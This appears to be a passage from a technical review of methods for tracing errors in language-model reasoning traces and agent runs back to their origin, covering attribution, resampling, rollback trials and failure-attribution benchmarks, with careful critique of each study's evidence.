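Among the clean cases, the heatmap alone showed a plausible reason for most failures on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. Whether a reason is plausible is a matter of judgement. The two annotators agreed on whether and how a failure was explained in only 47% to 71% of cases before they discussed their definitions, and in 88% of the EvalPlus cases afterwards.

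Many of the mathematical failures remained unexplained even with the graph. In one, the model had written that $1.0175^{20}$ is about 1.4 and had to add the next digit. It wrote 0 instead of 1 (the value is 1.4148). The error happened in a calculation inside the model's layers, so no earlier token was wrong or misleading. The graph adds up each hidden state into a single number, which hides the components that do the arithmetic. In another case, nearly all the relevance went to the marker at the start of the text, which has no content.

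The most common pattern on all four benchmarks was that a relevant token had too little influence, as the word "commas" did. Such errors are hard to trace backwards because a missing influence leaves no strong link to follow. In the comma example, the word is in the prompt, so it comes before every possible restore point. Repeating the instruction later in the prefix would be a more natural repair than a rollback.

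Tan and colleagues also hid the most relevant tokens one by one until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. They had to hide an average of 1.7 tokens over 60 failures, compared with 3.7 for a simpler method based only on derivatives. So the heatmaps identify tokens that affect the choice. However, they counted any change of first choice as a fix, even if the new token was also wrong, and reported no comparison with hiding tokens at random.

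### Resampling sentences

A long reasoning trace can contain thousands of tokens, and its errors may depend on whole statements more than on single words. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for the sentences that most influenced the rest of a trace. They used the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and ten competition problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect trace. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

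Their main measure compares two sets of 100 rollouts, one that keeps a sentence and continues after it, and one that starts just before the sentence and lets the model write another. If the model writes much the same sentence again, the comparison reveals little. The researchers therefore kept only the rollouts in which the new sentence had a different meaning. To judge this, a small model turned each sentence into a list of numbers, and two sentences counted as different if the similarity of their lists was below 0.8, the median for the whole dataset. With $S$ for the original sentence, $T$ for its replacement, and $A$ and $A'$ for the final answers with and without $S$,

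$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \text{ differs from } S)\;\big\|\;p(A)\,\big].$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions.

As with tokens, a sentence that the model nearly always writes can lower $V$ only slightly, but the filtered measure has no such limit. In the address example, it would compare a $V$ of 0.22 when the agent ignores the postcode with 0.90 when the agent checks it, revealing the habitual mistake that a search for drops misses. However, the agent would compare the postcode in only about four of 100 rollouts, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates are unreliable with fewer than about ten.

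The filter may also work badly for arithmetic. Most models of this kind rate two sentences that differ in a single digit as very similar, so the filter could treat a replacement that corrects a wrong digit as having the same meaning and exclude it from the comparison.

On average, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt, including those in which the model went back on an earlier step, affected the final answer more than calculations or recalled facts did. When the researchers instead cut the trace off and forced an immediate answer, as some earlier studies had done, calculations had the largest effect. This is probably because a plan often determines which calculations follow but doesn't supply the result needed for an immediate answer. Once the plan is written, a model that is allowed to continue will usually do the calculation anyway. A smaller model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed the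 same pattern.

This finding concerns averages for each type of sentence, so it doesn't conflict with the cliff that Ko and colleagues found at a wrong digit in a factorisation. Most calculations are routine and change nothing, but a rare slip can decide the answer. The measure also has no sign, so a sentence that changes the answers scores high whether it ruins the solution or rescues it.

In the paper's main example, a model recovers from a mistake while working out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It counted four bits for each of the five digits and got 20, but the first digit, 6, is 110 in binary and takes only three, so the answer is 19. The share of correct rollouts declined steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model proposed converting the number to decimal first. That sentence is the most important in the trace, and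 a rollback should keep it. Of five published alternatives to it, the two that led to the right answer also began to convert the whole number.

Working with sentences instead of tokens takes much less computation, but the amount is still large. For a trace of average length, 100 rollouts from each sentence come to about 30 million tokens, compared with nearly 900 million from each token.

### Attention between sentences

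Bogdan and colleagues also tried two measures that need no rollouts. Both rely on attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens so far.

For the first of these measures, the researchers calculated how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. Some attention heads, which the researchers called receiver heads, concentrated on a few sentences. The same heads tended to do this on different problems (a correlation of 0.67 between two halves of the data). A sentence's score is the average attention it gets from the receiver heads.

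Receiver heads seem to matter for reasoning, although the effect is modest. When the researchers disabled the strongest 512 of the model's 1,920 heads, ranked as receiver heads, accuracy on 32 problems fell from 64% to 28%. It fell to 37% when they instead disabled 512 other heads in the same layers. With 128 heads disabled, neither choice made a significant difference.

The other measure is attention suppression. The researchers blocked all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measured how much the model's predictions changed at each later token of the trace. This is meant to capture the direct effect of one sentence on another, whereas resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences in between. Blocking attention puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, so some of the change may be unrelated to the sentence's content.

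Both measures agree only weakly with resampling. The rank correlation was 0.22 for receiver heads and 0.20 for attention suppression, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart. The correlations were positive in 18 and 19 of the 20 traces, so the agreement is real. Bogdan and colleagues consider it substantial given that the methods measure partly different things and the resampling estimates are noisy, but it is too weak for either measure to replace resampling. If two rankings have a correlation of 0.22 and are roughly normal, a sentence in the top tenth of one has about an 18% chance of being in the top tenth of the other, compared with 10% by chance. The correlations cover only a sentence's effect on later sentences, not its effect on whether the final answer is right.

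The measures disagree about sentences that check earlier work, which received some of the most attention from receiver heads but had little effect on the final answer in the resampling experiments. *Thought Anchors* also notes that a sentence's position affects its receiver-head score. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applied the same score to traces from a 7-billion-parameter model and again found many planning and self-reflective sentences among the high scorers. This supports the pattern for attention but doesn't further test whether attention identifies the sentences that change the answer.

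### Removing one unit at a time

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttriCoT, a method from IBM Research that measures influence by deleting text. The researchers divide the prompt, the reasoning and the answer into units, such as sentences or paragraphs. They delete one unit, pass the remaining text through the model, and record the average log-probability of the tokens in each later unit. If deleting unit $i$ makes unit $t$ much less likely, then $t$ depended on $i$.

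They then fit a linear model for each unit $t$:

$$\frac{1}{n_t}\log P(\text{unit } t \mid \text{units present}) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_{i<t} \beta_{i,t}\, I_i.$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of tokens in the unit, $I_i$ is 1 if unit $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, and $\beta_{i,t}$ is the influence of $i$ on $t$. In the default version, which deletes only one unit at a time, the fit is exact and $\beta_{i,t}$ is the log-probability with unit $i$ minus the log-probability without it. Regression is needed only in an extended version that also deletes pairs of units.

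With $S$ units in the prompt and $T$ in the output, the default version takes $S+T$ passes through the model, plus one for the original text. The model generates no text in these passes. For a trace like those in *Thought Anchors*, with 144 units and 4,208 tokens, it would process about 600,000 tokens, a fiftieth of what 100 rollouts per sentence would generate. Processing existing text is also faster than generating new text, because the model can process all the tokens at once.

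To test the scores, Wei and colleagues deleted the units with the highest influence on a given unit, up to a fifth of all earlier units, and measured how far that unit's log-probability fell. They used four reasoning models with 8 or 14 billion parameters. The table shows how much larger the fall was for AttriCoT than for a version of the suppression measure from *Thought Anchors* and for the better result from asking a language model to rank the units. Each range covers the four models.

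| Dataset | Advantage over suppression | Advantage over asking a model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3% to 19% | 41% to 131% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 10% to 17% | 46% to 87% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 9% to 16% | 48% to 114% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 12% to 21% | 40% to 118% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 0% to 4% | 31% to 107% |

On the logic puzzles, suppression did slightly better for one model. The extended version took twice as much computation and usually improved the results by about 1% or less.

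The comparison favours AttriCoT, because the test measures the same quantity AttriCoT uses for its scores. When the test deletes only the top unit, no other ranking can do better, since AttriCoT already picks the unit whose deletion lowers the log-probability most. Its advantage over suppression is therefore unsurprising. Its much larger advantage over asking a model is more informative, because it suggests that a language model can't reliably tell by reading which earlier steps a later step depended on. None of these tests measured whether the scores identify the origin of an error.

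Deleting one unit can also hide the origin of an error if a later unit repeats the same information. In the address example, the wrong person's customer number appears when the agent picks that person at step 2 and again in the record it reads at step 3. If we delete only step 2, the agent will probably still overwrite the wrong address, because the number remains in step 3. Step 2 then gets a low score for its influence on step 4, although it is where the run went wrong. A rollback to before step 2 would remove both copies, because it also removes everything after that point.

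### Detecting errors from the graph

An attribution graph might also have a different shape when the model makes a mistake. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. They replaced one component in each layer with a transcoder, a network trained to do the same job using a small number of active features. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as multiplication. For each reasoning step, they traced the strongest influences from the model's next-token scores back through the features to the earlier text. They summarised each graph in numbers, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected, and trained a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step was wrong.

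The table gives the classifier's AUROC, which is the chance that it ranks a random wrong step above a random correct one. Random guessing would score 50%. The other methods used the model's output probabilities or its hidden states.

| Task | Wrong steps | AUROC | Best other method | False alarms when catching 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True/false expressions | 0.2% | 75.9% | 58.8% | 79% of correct steps |
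| Arithmetic expressions | 1.2% | 92.5% | 76.5% | 37% of correct steps |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 70.2% | 62.6% | 80% of correct steps |

The graphs clearly contain information about errors that the simpler signals miss, but the classifier would be hard to use as an alarm. On arithmetic, its best task, a threshold that catches 95% of the errors would also flag 37% of the correct steps. Because errors are rare, only about 3% of the flagged steps would be wrong. The classifier also transfers poorly. After training on arithmetic, it scored 57.0% on GSM8K, below the best simple method, although training on all three tasks together restored most of its accuracy. Zhao and colleagues say the method needs too much computation for practical use and present it as a way to study errors.

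A secondary result is more interesting for choosing a restore point. The main experiments used the graph at the end of each step, after any mistake. When the researchers used the graph at the end of the previous step, the AUROC was still 86.0% on arithmetic and 70.3% on GSM8K, so there is some warning of a mistake before the model writes it. But the classifier may only be recognising that a difficult step comes next, in which case going further back wouldn't help.

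The researchers discarded every step after the first wrong one, because such a step can be a correct calculation on a wrong number. Most disagreements between their annotators involved such steps. The results therefore don't show whether a graph can distinguish a new error from an inherited one.

In two cases, Zhao and colleagues repaired an error by changing a single feature. To evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model computed 5 + 9 = 14 and then multiplied by 7 before adding 7, which gave 105. The graph showed a highly active feature associated with multiplication. The researchers went back to just before the error, set this feature to zero and let the model continue. It then added 7 first and got the correct answer, 147. In the other case, the model gave −42 for −(5 + 4 × 9). Strengthening a multiplication feature changed the answer to the correct −41.

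Changing one feature and seeing the error disappear is better evidence of a cause than a correlation is. But these are two chosen examples, and the paper doesn't give a success rate for such repairs or compare them with sampling again from the same point. The model solved 95% of arithmetic problems with three operations, like the first example, so a second attempt might also have worked. The repair also began at a step the classifier had already flagged, so it tests what went wrong there, not whether something earlier led to it.

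### Influence and fault

These methods measure how much a sentence influences the output, not whether the sentence is correct. A correct sentence that the rest of the text depends on will score as high as a mistake, and often higher. When the agent in the address example overwrites the wrong address, the greatest influence on that action is probably the user's instruction to change an address, because without it the agent would have changed nothing. The instruction is correct, so deleting it would not be a repair.

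Comparing the action with a correct alternative removes part of this problem. If the alternative is a call with the right person's customer number, the instruction favours both calls about equally and mostly cancels out. The wrong person's entry in the customer list does not cancel, because it favours only the wrong call. But that entry is also correct, and the agent made the mistake when using it. In a similar example from *DeFA*, one agent retrieves a table of film rankings, and another makes the decisive error four steps later when it uses the table to compare two rankings.

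A sentence can also pass on an error that it didn't introduce. In one of the failed traces in *Thought Anchors*, the model had to work out how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. It counted 48 fours in the units place, but there are 49. It then correctly added 48, 50 and 89 to get 187, and correctly subtracted 98 to get 89, but the right answer is 90. The sentence with the subtraction raised the probability of six later sentences that questioned or rechecked the work by between 0.16 and 0.28, even though it was wrong only because it used the incorrect total. One of the later checks returned to the hundreds place, where the count was already right.

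Finding a fault therefore requires judging content as well as measuring influence. Under the rule in *TRACE* (2026), which is about agents, a step introduced the error if the error is present in its output but not in its input. In the page-number example, this rule excludes the subtraction and the addition, because both received a wrong number, and traces the error to the count of the units place. *TRACE* uses a language model to apply the rule by reading the agent's written reasoning, and assumes that this reasoning names the sources behind each decision. The method will fail if the agent relied on something it didn't mention.

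The rule can also miss errors of omission. In the address example, the agent should have compared the postcode at step 3, but the rule doesn't count that step as the error because its input already contains the wrong person. Attribution can't find the omission either, because a comparison the agent never wrote has no tokens to score.

### From strong links to a restore point

A backward search can combine influence and judgement. It starts at the visible error and uses attribution to find the few earlier units on which the error depended most. A person or a model then checks whether each of them is sound. If one is faulty, the search moves back to the units it depended on, and continues until it reaches a faulty unit whose inputs are sound. The restore point is just before that unit. Going back one link at a time also helps with the repeated customer number, because the search can get from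 step 4 to the record in step 3, and from there to the choice in step 2, even if deleting step 2 alone has little effect on step 4.

*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a visual tool for tracing an error back to its source. In one case, the tool had marked the final answer of a 97-step trace as affected by earlier errors. The user clicked on the answer, saw the chain of steps it depended on, and followed it back to the step that had introduced the error. How well this works depends on whether the links between steps are correct, and a link that looks logical to a reader may not be one the model used.

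The candidate must also be tested. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) starts from the point where a failure can be reliably observed, shortlists earlier steps that might have caused it, repairs each one and checks whether the inconsistency goes away. For rollback, it would be more direct to draw new rollouts from just before and just after each candidate. With five candidates and 100 rollouts from each of the ten points, this would take about 2 million tokens for a trace of the length used in *Thought Anchors*, compared with 30 million for resampling from every sentence.

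A shortlist saves work only if it includes the step where the failure began. The weak correlations between attention and resampling suggest that a list based on attention alone would often omit that step. If resampling at each candidate leaves the outcome unchanged, the failure may have begun elsewhere in the trace or may have no single origin. Only resampling from more points can distinguish these two cases.

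## Trials of rollback within a single text

Several groups have built rollback into generation and measured whether more runs succeed. A higher success rate doesn't prove that the software went back to the right place. As explained earlier, the average success probability $V$ among failed runs never rises from one token to the next, so going back further tends to help even if the restore point is random. To show that a method finds good restore points, a trial has to compare it with random rewinds of the same depth.

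### Rolling back code after a failed check

Programming suits rollback because software can test a program while the model is still writing it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?*, used this procedure:

1. The model writes one line.
2. The software patches the unfinished program so that it can run, then checks its syntax, runs the example tests supplied with the task and looks for repeated lines.
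3. If the program passes, the software keeps the line and asks for the next one.
4. If it fails, the software deletes everything from the reported error line onwards, and the model continues from there.
5. If the error has no usable line, or the program has failed more than twice in a row at the same line, the software goes back to the most uncertain statement so far. In the main version, this is the statement containing the token with the highest entropy.
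6. After each rollback, the software multiplies the sampling weight of the first deleted token by 0.9, which makes the model less likely to repeat itself.

The finished program counts as correct if it passes a separate set of hidden tests. The table compares three strategies for CodeLlama-7B, each limited to 1,536 tokens per task. HumanEval has 164 short Python tasks, and CodeForces2305 has 90 competition problems.

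| Strategy | HumanEval solved | Tokens used per task | Rollbacks per task | CodeForces2305 solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart from scratch | 23.17% | 1,224 | none | 2.22% |
| Return to the error line | 32.32% | 935 | 72.2 | 2.22% |
| Full method | 41.46% | 644 | 13.4 | 4.44% |

On the competition problems, the full method solved four and the others two each, which is too few to compare.

Restarting was a weak baseline here because the temperature was only 0.2. At that setting, a token whose score is 1 higher than that of its only alternative has a 99.3% chance of being drawn, so a restarted model mostly writes the same program again. The two rollback strategies, by contrast, used the penalty in step 6, which pushed the model towards something new, so part of their advantage over restarting may come from more varied attempts.

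Wu and colleagues also compared the full method with restarting on seven models and six benchmarks, and found gains of up to 26 percentage points. They report a temperature of zero for these runs, at which every restart would produce the same program. CodeLlama-7B's score on HumanEval fits this, since it was 0.23 both with restarts and with a single attempt. But a rollback without the penalty would also reproduce the deleted text at temperature zero, and that version scored 0.37, so at least some runs probably used another setting.

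Comparing the two rollback strategies is cleaner because they differ only in whether uncertainty can change the restore point. The full method solved 68 HumanEval tasks and error-line rollback solved 53. This difference of 9.1 percentage points comes from a single run and has a standard error of about 5.3 points if we treat the two sets of results as independent.

A separate ablation, in which the researchers removed parts of the method, supports the same conclusion. Ordinary decoding solved 23% of the HumanEval tasks, rollback guided by uncertainty alone solved 27%, rollback guided by the reported error solved 33%, and the full method solved 39%. The error message was therefore a better guide for rollback than the model's confidence.

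The rollback counts suggest that uncertainty helped by letting the full method leave the error line. Error-line rollback went back 72 times per task but generated only 935 tokens, or about 13 per rollback, so it must often have rewritten the same line. A rule that left the line without using uncertainty might have worked just as well. Wu and colleagues tried eight measures of uncertainty, and all scored between 0.36 and 0.44 for this model on HumanEval. With 164 tasks, differences of that size are hard to distinguish from chance. We would expect similar scores if leaving the error line mattered more than where the software went next. The study could have tested this by returning to a random earlier statement, but it didn't.

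### How close the rollbacks came to the error

Wu and colleagues report that, on HumanEval, 85.84% of the restore points chosen by uncertainty were within three lines of the reported error. This figure covers only 226 of 1,346 such rollbacks, because the other 1,120 had no error line to compare with.

Nearly all of the missing cases were probably programs that ran but gave a wrong answer. The same experiment recorded 1,102 rollbacks after a failed test assertion, which is a line in the test stating what the result should be. On the competition problems, 534 of the 951 uncertainty-based rollbacks had no comparable line, and the same number of rollbacks followed a failed assertion. An assertion fails in the test rather than in the program, so it doesn't identify a faulty line. The 85.84% therefore describes mostly crashes and syntax errors and leaves out wrong answers, whose origin is usually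 harder to find.

Three lines is also a generous margin in a short program. Since the software checks after every line, an error will often be in the newest one. If the error is on the last line, a randomly chosen line falls within three lines of it 80% of the time in a five-line program and 40% of the time in a ten-line program.

It is also unclear whether the restore point should be close to the reported line. When a usable line exists, the software uses uncertainty to choose a restore point only after repeated returns to that line have failed. If the mistake is somewhere else, a restore point near the line may lead to the same failure again.

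The study also found that the next check passed after 77.93% of these rollbacks. This is weak evidence too, because the text before the restore point had already passed and the next check covers only one more line.

One published correction shows why a deeper rewind can be necessary. The task was to split a string of parentheses into groups. The model began listing special cases, such as "()" and "()()", until the repetition check stopped it. After the rollback, it wrote a loop that handles any string. The poor approach began with the first special case, so deleting only the latest case would have left the pattern in the prefix.

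Entropy may be least useful for finding undefined names and invalid values, which a model can produce with confidence. It averaged 1.85 at syntax errors but only 0.94 at undefined names and 0.70 at invalid values.

### Going back one token

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Latent Phase-Shift Rollback*, looked for errors in the model's hidden states instead of running tests. They used Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, and compared the state $h_t$ at layer 16 with the state at the previous token:

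$$c_t = \frac{h_t \cdot h_{t-1}}{\lVert h_t\rVert\,\lVert h_{t-1}\rVert}.$$

This number, the cosine similarity, is 1 if the two states point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The detector fires when $c_t$ is below −0.6 and the entropy, calculated from the same layer, is above 2.5. The software then discards the newest token, adds a steering vector to the hidden state and has the model generate a token again. The software has 142 of these vectors, built from the differences between hidden states in wrong attempts and in correct solutions.

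The method always goes back one token, so it can correct a slip as it happens but can't return to an earlier choice. In one example, the model was factoring $x^2 - 5x + 6$ and began to write $(x-2)(x+3)$. The detector fired, and the model wrote $(x-2)(x-3)$ instead.

The method raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 28.8% with greedy decoding to 44.0%. It solved 80 problems that greedy decoding failed and missed four that greedy decoding solved. Taking a majority vote over 16 sampled solutions reached 36.2% on the same set. Accuracy on school-level problems rose from 79.8% to 81.6%, and on 60 harder competition problems the method and greedy decoding each solved five.

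The detector itself performed much less well. Gupta and Kumar tested it on 200 problems:

| | Wrong final answer | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Detector fired | 40 | 11 |
| Detector did not fire | 110 | 39 |

The detector flagged 51 solutions, and 40 of them had wrong answers, so its precision was 0.784. There were 150 wrong answers in total, so its recall was 0.267. But three quarters of all the answers were wrong, so flagging solutions at random would have given a precision of about 0.75. The detector flagged 26.7% of the wrong solutions and 22.0% of the right ones, a difference smaller than its standard error of 7 percentage points. The test scored whole solutions, so it didn't measure whether the detector fired at the mistake.

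The false alarms rarely turned a correct solution into a wrong one. If the detector fired on 22% of the 144 MATH-500 problems that greedy decoding solved, it interrupted about 32 correct solutions, and only four became wrong. However, the detector fired on 62% of the problems in the main experiment and only about 26% in this test, and the two rates are hard to reconcile.

Better detection didn't bring better results either. Wrong answers were easiest to detect at layer 14 (AUROC 0.718, compared with 0.652 at layer 16), but using that layer raised accuracy only to 29.2%. The steering vectors had been fitted to layer 16, so the gain must depend at least partly on those vectors.

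Some of the gain could also come from longer solutions. The method used an average of 752 tokens per problem, about three times as many as greedy decoding. It made only 1.61 rollbacks per problem, and each required one extra pass through the model, so the rest of the increase must have been additional text, which may have let the model reason at greater length. The majority vote used more tokens, 4,070 per problem, but divided them among separate solutions.

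Gupta and Kumar also report that going back one token works better than going back two or three, with accuracies of 0.443, 0.418 and 0.391 on 100 problems. But a single run on 100 problems can only give a whole-number percentage, and averaging three runs couldn't produce 0.418. Until someone explains these figures, they are poor evidence against going back more than one token.

A version that steered constantly with a fixed vector and no detector scored 29.0%, so steering doesn't help at every token. There is no comparison with a version that interrupts the model equally often but at random moments, with the same choice of steering vectors.

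### Using feedback to choose the restore point

A failed test or a user's complaint can also help to locate an error in text the model has already written. Chitale, Madhavan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling via Error Localization*, introduced TTEL, which compares how likely the model finds its own text with and without such feedback. It cuts the text at the step where the comparison places the error and starts a new branch from there. A simple form of the comparison, for token $y_t$, is

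$$d_t = \ln P(y_t \mid \text{prefix}) - \ln P(y_t \mid \text{prefix, feedback}).$$

If someone tells the agent in the address example that it changed the wrong person's record, the probability of picking that person at step 2 might fall from 0.34 to 0.02, which makes $d_t$ about 2.8. Feedback can also expose a confident mistake, such as the agent's habit of skipping the postcode comparison, because the mistake then seems much less likely.

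On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, Qwen3-8B with TTEL solved 71.0% of the problems at least once in 64 attempts. These attempts used 360,400 tokens, compared with 735,000 for 64 independent attempts. Chitale and colleagues also report that TTEL outperformed competing methods for the same number of tokens, including on two mathematics competitions.

If the first attempt was written in full and the other 63 were new endings, each ending was on average about 48% as long as a full attempt, so TTEL kept roughly half of the text. Cuts at random positions would also keep about half, so the saving in tokens doesn't show that TTEL finds the error. The relevant test is whether its restore points lead to more correct programs than random ones do.

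*TISD* (2026) includes a similar test with the same model and benchmark. The study is about a training method in which a student model learns from a teacher model. In each of 181 failed programs, the researchers picked a position, replaced the student's token there with the teacher's, and let either the student or the teacher write the rest.

| Position | Success when the student finishes | Success when the teacher finishes |
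|---|---|---|
| Where the two disagree most | 9.9% | 13.3% |
| Where their first choices first differ | 6.1% | 17.1% |
| Random | 1.7% | 8.3% |

When the student finished the program, replacing the token at the point of greatest disagreement led to 18 successes, compared with three for random positions, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But the random positions were not matched for depth. The two models also probably agree on most tokens, so the replacement often changes nothing at a random position. The test therefore shows an advantage for changing the token at a point of disagreement, but it doesn't isolate the value of rewinding there.

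Of the two disagreement rules, the one that picks the earlier point worked better when the teacher continued, and the one that picks the point of greatest disagreement worked better when the student continued. The difference, 18 successes against 11, could easily be chance. If it is real, the best restore point depends on which model continues.

A model can also choose the restore point by reading its own work. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), the model writes its reasoning as a series of complete steps. After a failed attempt, it names the first wrong step, and the software deletes that step and everything after it, then samples again from there. The paper reports that models locate errors more reliably in such steps than in ordinary reasoning.

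One version of the method also puts the criticism of the failed attempt into the new prompt. This matters most for habitual mistakes, which a second attempt without the criticism would usually repeat.

### Resampling solutions that were right

Reasoning models often solve a problem, then try it again in another way before giving a final answer. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) used rollback in *FoE* ("Forest of Errors") to test how robust these successive solutions were. They took Qwen3-8B solutions that had reached the right answer, cut each at between 10% and 80% of its length, and sampled 100 new endings from every cut.

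New endings were wrong 0.69% of the time on average for the first solution, and 14.85%, 21.76% and about 18% of the time for the second, third and fourth. This puts the success probability $V$ at about 0.99 within the first solutions and 0.82 within the later ones. How far into a solution the cut came made little difference.

The set of problems differed from one solution to the next, because a problem counted towards the fourth solution only if the model wrote at least four. The model may do so more often on problems that are hard for it, which could explain some of the gap. Every original solution was correct, so the experiment measures how easily a success can turn into a failure and doesn't test whether rollback repairs failures.

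Another result in the paper suggests the end of the model's first solution as a natural restore point. Jiang and colleagues looked at cases from a 2025 mathematics competition in which Qwen3-8B's first solution, its later solutions or both were wrong. The later solutions turned a right answer into a wrong one in 15.5% of these cases and corrected a wrong one in only 5.4%. Going back to the end of a correct first solution would recover the answer, but the software would need some way to determine that the solution was correct.

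Jiang and colleagues also studied how far back a repair has to go. They used a language model to link each error in a trace to the earlier error that seemed to have caused it, which produced trees of errors with one root each. When the researchers corrected a later error but not its source, the source produced another error within 15 decoding steps in 84.2% of cases. When they corrected the root after a small tree had formed, the finished tree contained 42% as many errors as the tree in an uncorrected copy of the run.

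These results support going back before the root, but they come from supplying a correction, while a plain rollback only gives the model another chance to find one. Counting errors per tree may also exaggerate the benefit, because once the root is correct, a new error is less likely to be linked to it and may start another tree instead. The number of correct final answers would better measure whether the repair worked.

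### Rewriting recent tokens

A model can also revise its text without looking for an error. *Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (Gat, Shaul and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that repeatedly revisits the tokens in a window of recent text and may replace them. After further training on 100 billion tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model improved by a relative 10% or so on reasoning and programming benchmarks, which would raise a score of 40% to 44%.

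The method doesn't need a trigger to start revising, so a faulty trigger can't cause it to miss an error. But it can't change a choice that has already left the window. It could correct a wrong digit soon after the model writes it, but probably not a misreading of the question many lines earlier.

### Depth, budget and random rewinds

| Trial | What triggers a rewind | How far back it goes | Comparison of cost |
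|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | A failed check | To the error line, then to the most uncertain statement | Same token limit as restarting |
| Gupta and Kumar | A reversal in the hidden state with high entropy | One token | About three times the tokens of greedy decoding |
| Chitale and colleagues | Feedback on an attempt | To the step located by comparing probabilities | Success measured against tokens generated |
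| Jiang and colleagues | None, the researchers cut every solution | To fixed shares of the length | 100 new endings from every cut |
| *Corrector Sampling* | None, revision is routine | Within a window of recent tokens | Compared with standard sampling |

Neither Wu and colleagues nor Gupta and Kumar tried random rewinds of the same depth, and TTEL's main published comparison is with independent sampling. The closest test is in *TISD*, which uses random positions but does not match the rewind depth.

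Such a test would be fairly simple to add. Researchers could record how far back a method goes in each failed run, shuffle these distances among the runs, and rewind each run by its new distance. The original and shuffled restore points would then have the same distribution of distances. If both also had the same number of tokens for new attempts, any remaining advantage for the method would come from choosing the right place in each text.

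The test would need more data than the HumanEval ablation had. Each method would need about 500 independent tasks for the difference between success rates of 0.33 and 0.39 to reach two standard errors. Running both methods on the same tasks, with several attempts at each, would reduce that number.

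## Agent failures located from the recorded transcript

When an agent fails, the record of its run is often the only evidence available. Rerunning the agent costs money and can do harm if the steps include sending emails or deleting files. Failure attribution is the task of identifying the step or agent responsible for a failed trajectory. In its simplest form, a judge, usually a language model, reads the trajectory and tries to identify which step was the decisive error, as defined earlier, without rerunning anything.

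### Who&When and its successors

Who&When, the collection that Zhang, Yin and colleagues published in 2025, contains 184 failed runs. An algorithm assembled the teams of agents behind 126 of them, and people designed the agents behind the other 58. For each run, people recorded which agent was responsible, at which step, and what went wrong. The researchers compared three ways of prompting a judge:

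- All at once: the judge reads the whole run and names a step.
- Step by step: the judge reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers decisive.
- Binary search: the judge decides which half of the run contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

Step-level accuracy was about 14% in early results. A long run can make the error harder for a judge to locate. With binary search, for example, a run of 64 steps takes six decisions, and a judge that gets each one right 80% of the time gets all six right only 26% of the time.

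Accuracy has since risen a lot, mostly through methods that do more than ask a model for the answer. The table gives the share of runs in which each method identified the labelled step. The figures come from *ReCast* and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the SOAP method. ErrorProbe uses one prompt to analyse the run and another to verify the analysis. CHIEF is the method from *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*. *AgenTracer* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on over 2,000 failed runs, which it labelled by planting faults and by replaying runs with changes.

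| Method | Model | Algorithm-built teams | Hand-built agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random step | None | 16.4% | 5.8% |
| All at once | GPT-4o | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Step by step | GPT-4o | 20.6% | 13.8% |
| Binary search | GPT-4o | 22.2% | 4.6% |
| All at once | GPT-5.6 Luna | 27.4% | 18.4% |
| Step by step | GPT-5.6 Luna | 32.0% | 19.0% |
| AgenTracer | Its own 8B model | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| ErrorProbe | GPT-4o | 38.6% | 21.8% |
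| CHIEF | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 39.8% | 24.1% |
| ReCast | Qwen3.5-27B | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| SOAP | Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% |

Wizwand's *who and when*, a web page that collects benchmark results, lists 41.38% for the hand-built agents, which is higher than the result for either ReCast or SOAP. The best methods name the labelled step in a little under half of the runs from algorithm-built teams and about two fifths of the runs from hand-built ones. Naming only the agent is easier, and the same page lists results of 68% and 73% for this task.

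Small differences in the table mean very little. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested on half of the runs, so SOAP's 34.5% is an average of 10 correct answers out of 29. The standard error for a single test set of that size is about nine percentage points. Even the newer model's advantage at reading step by step is uncertain for the hand-built agents, where GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 11 correct out of 58 and GPT-4o averaged 4 out of 29. All the models in the table date from July 2026 or earlier, and later ones may do better.

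### How far people agree

A judge can't be expected to match the labels more often than a second careful person would. If two people picked the same step in 80% of runs, a judge as good as either of them would score about 80%. People are likely to disagree when the decisive step is open to interpretation. In the address example, one reader could reasonably blame the wrong pick at step 2, while another could blame the missing comparison at step 3.

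People agree well on broader questions. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, people sorted failures on a software engineering benchmark by cause, for example an agent error or a defect in the task. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.929, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But people who agree that the agent was at fault can still disagree about which step went wrong.

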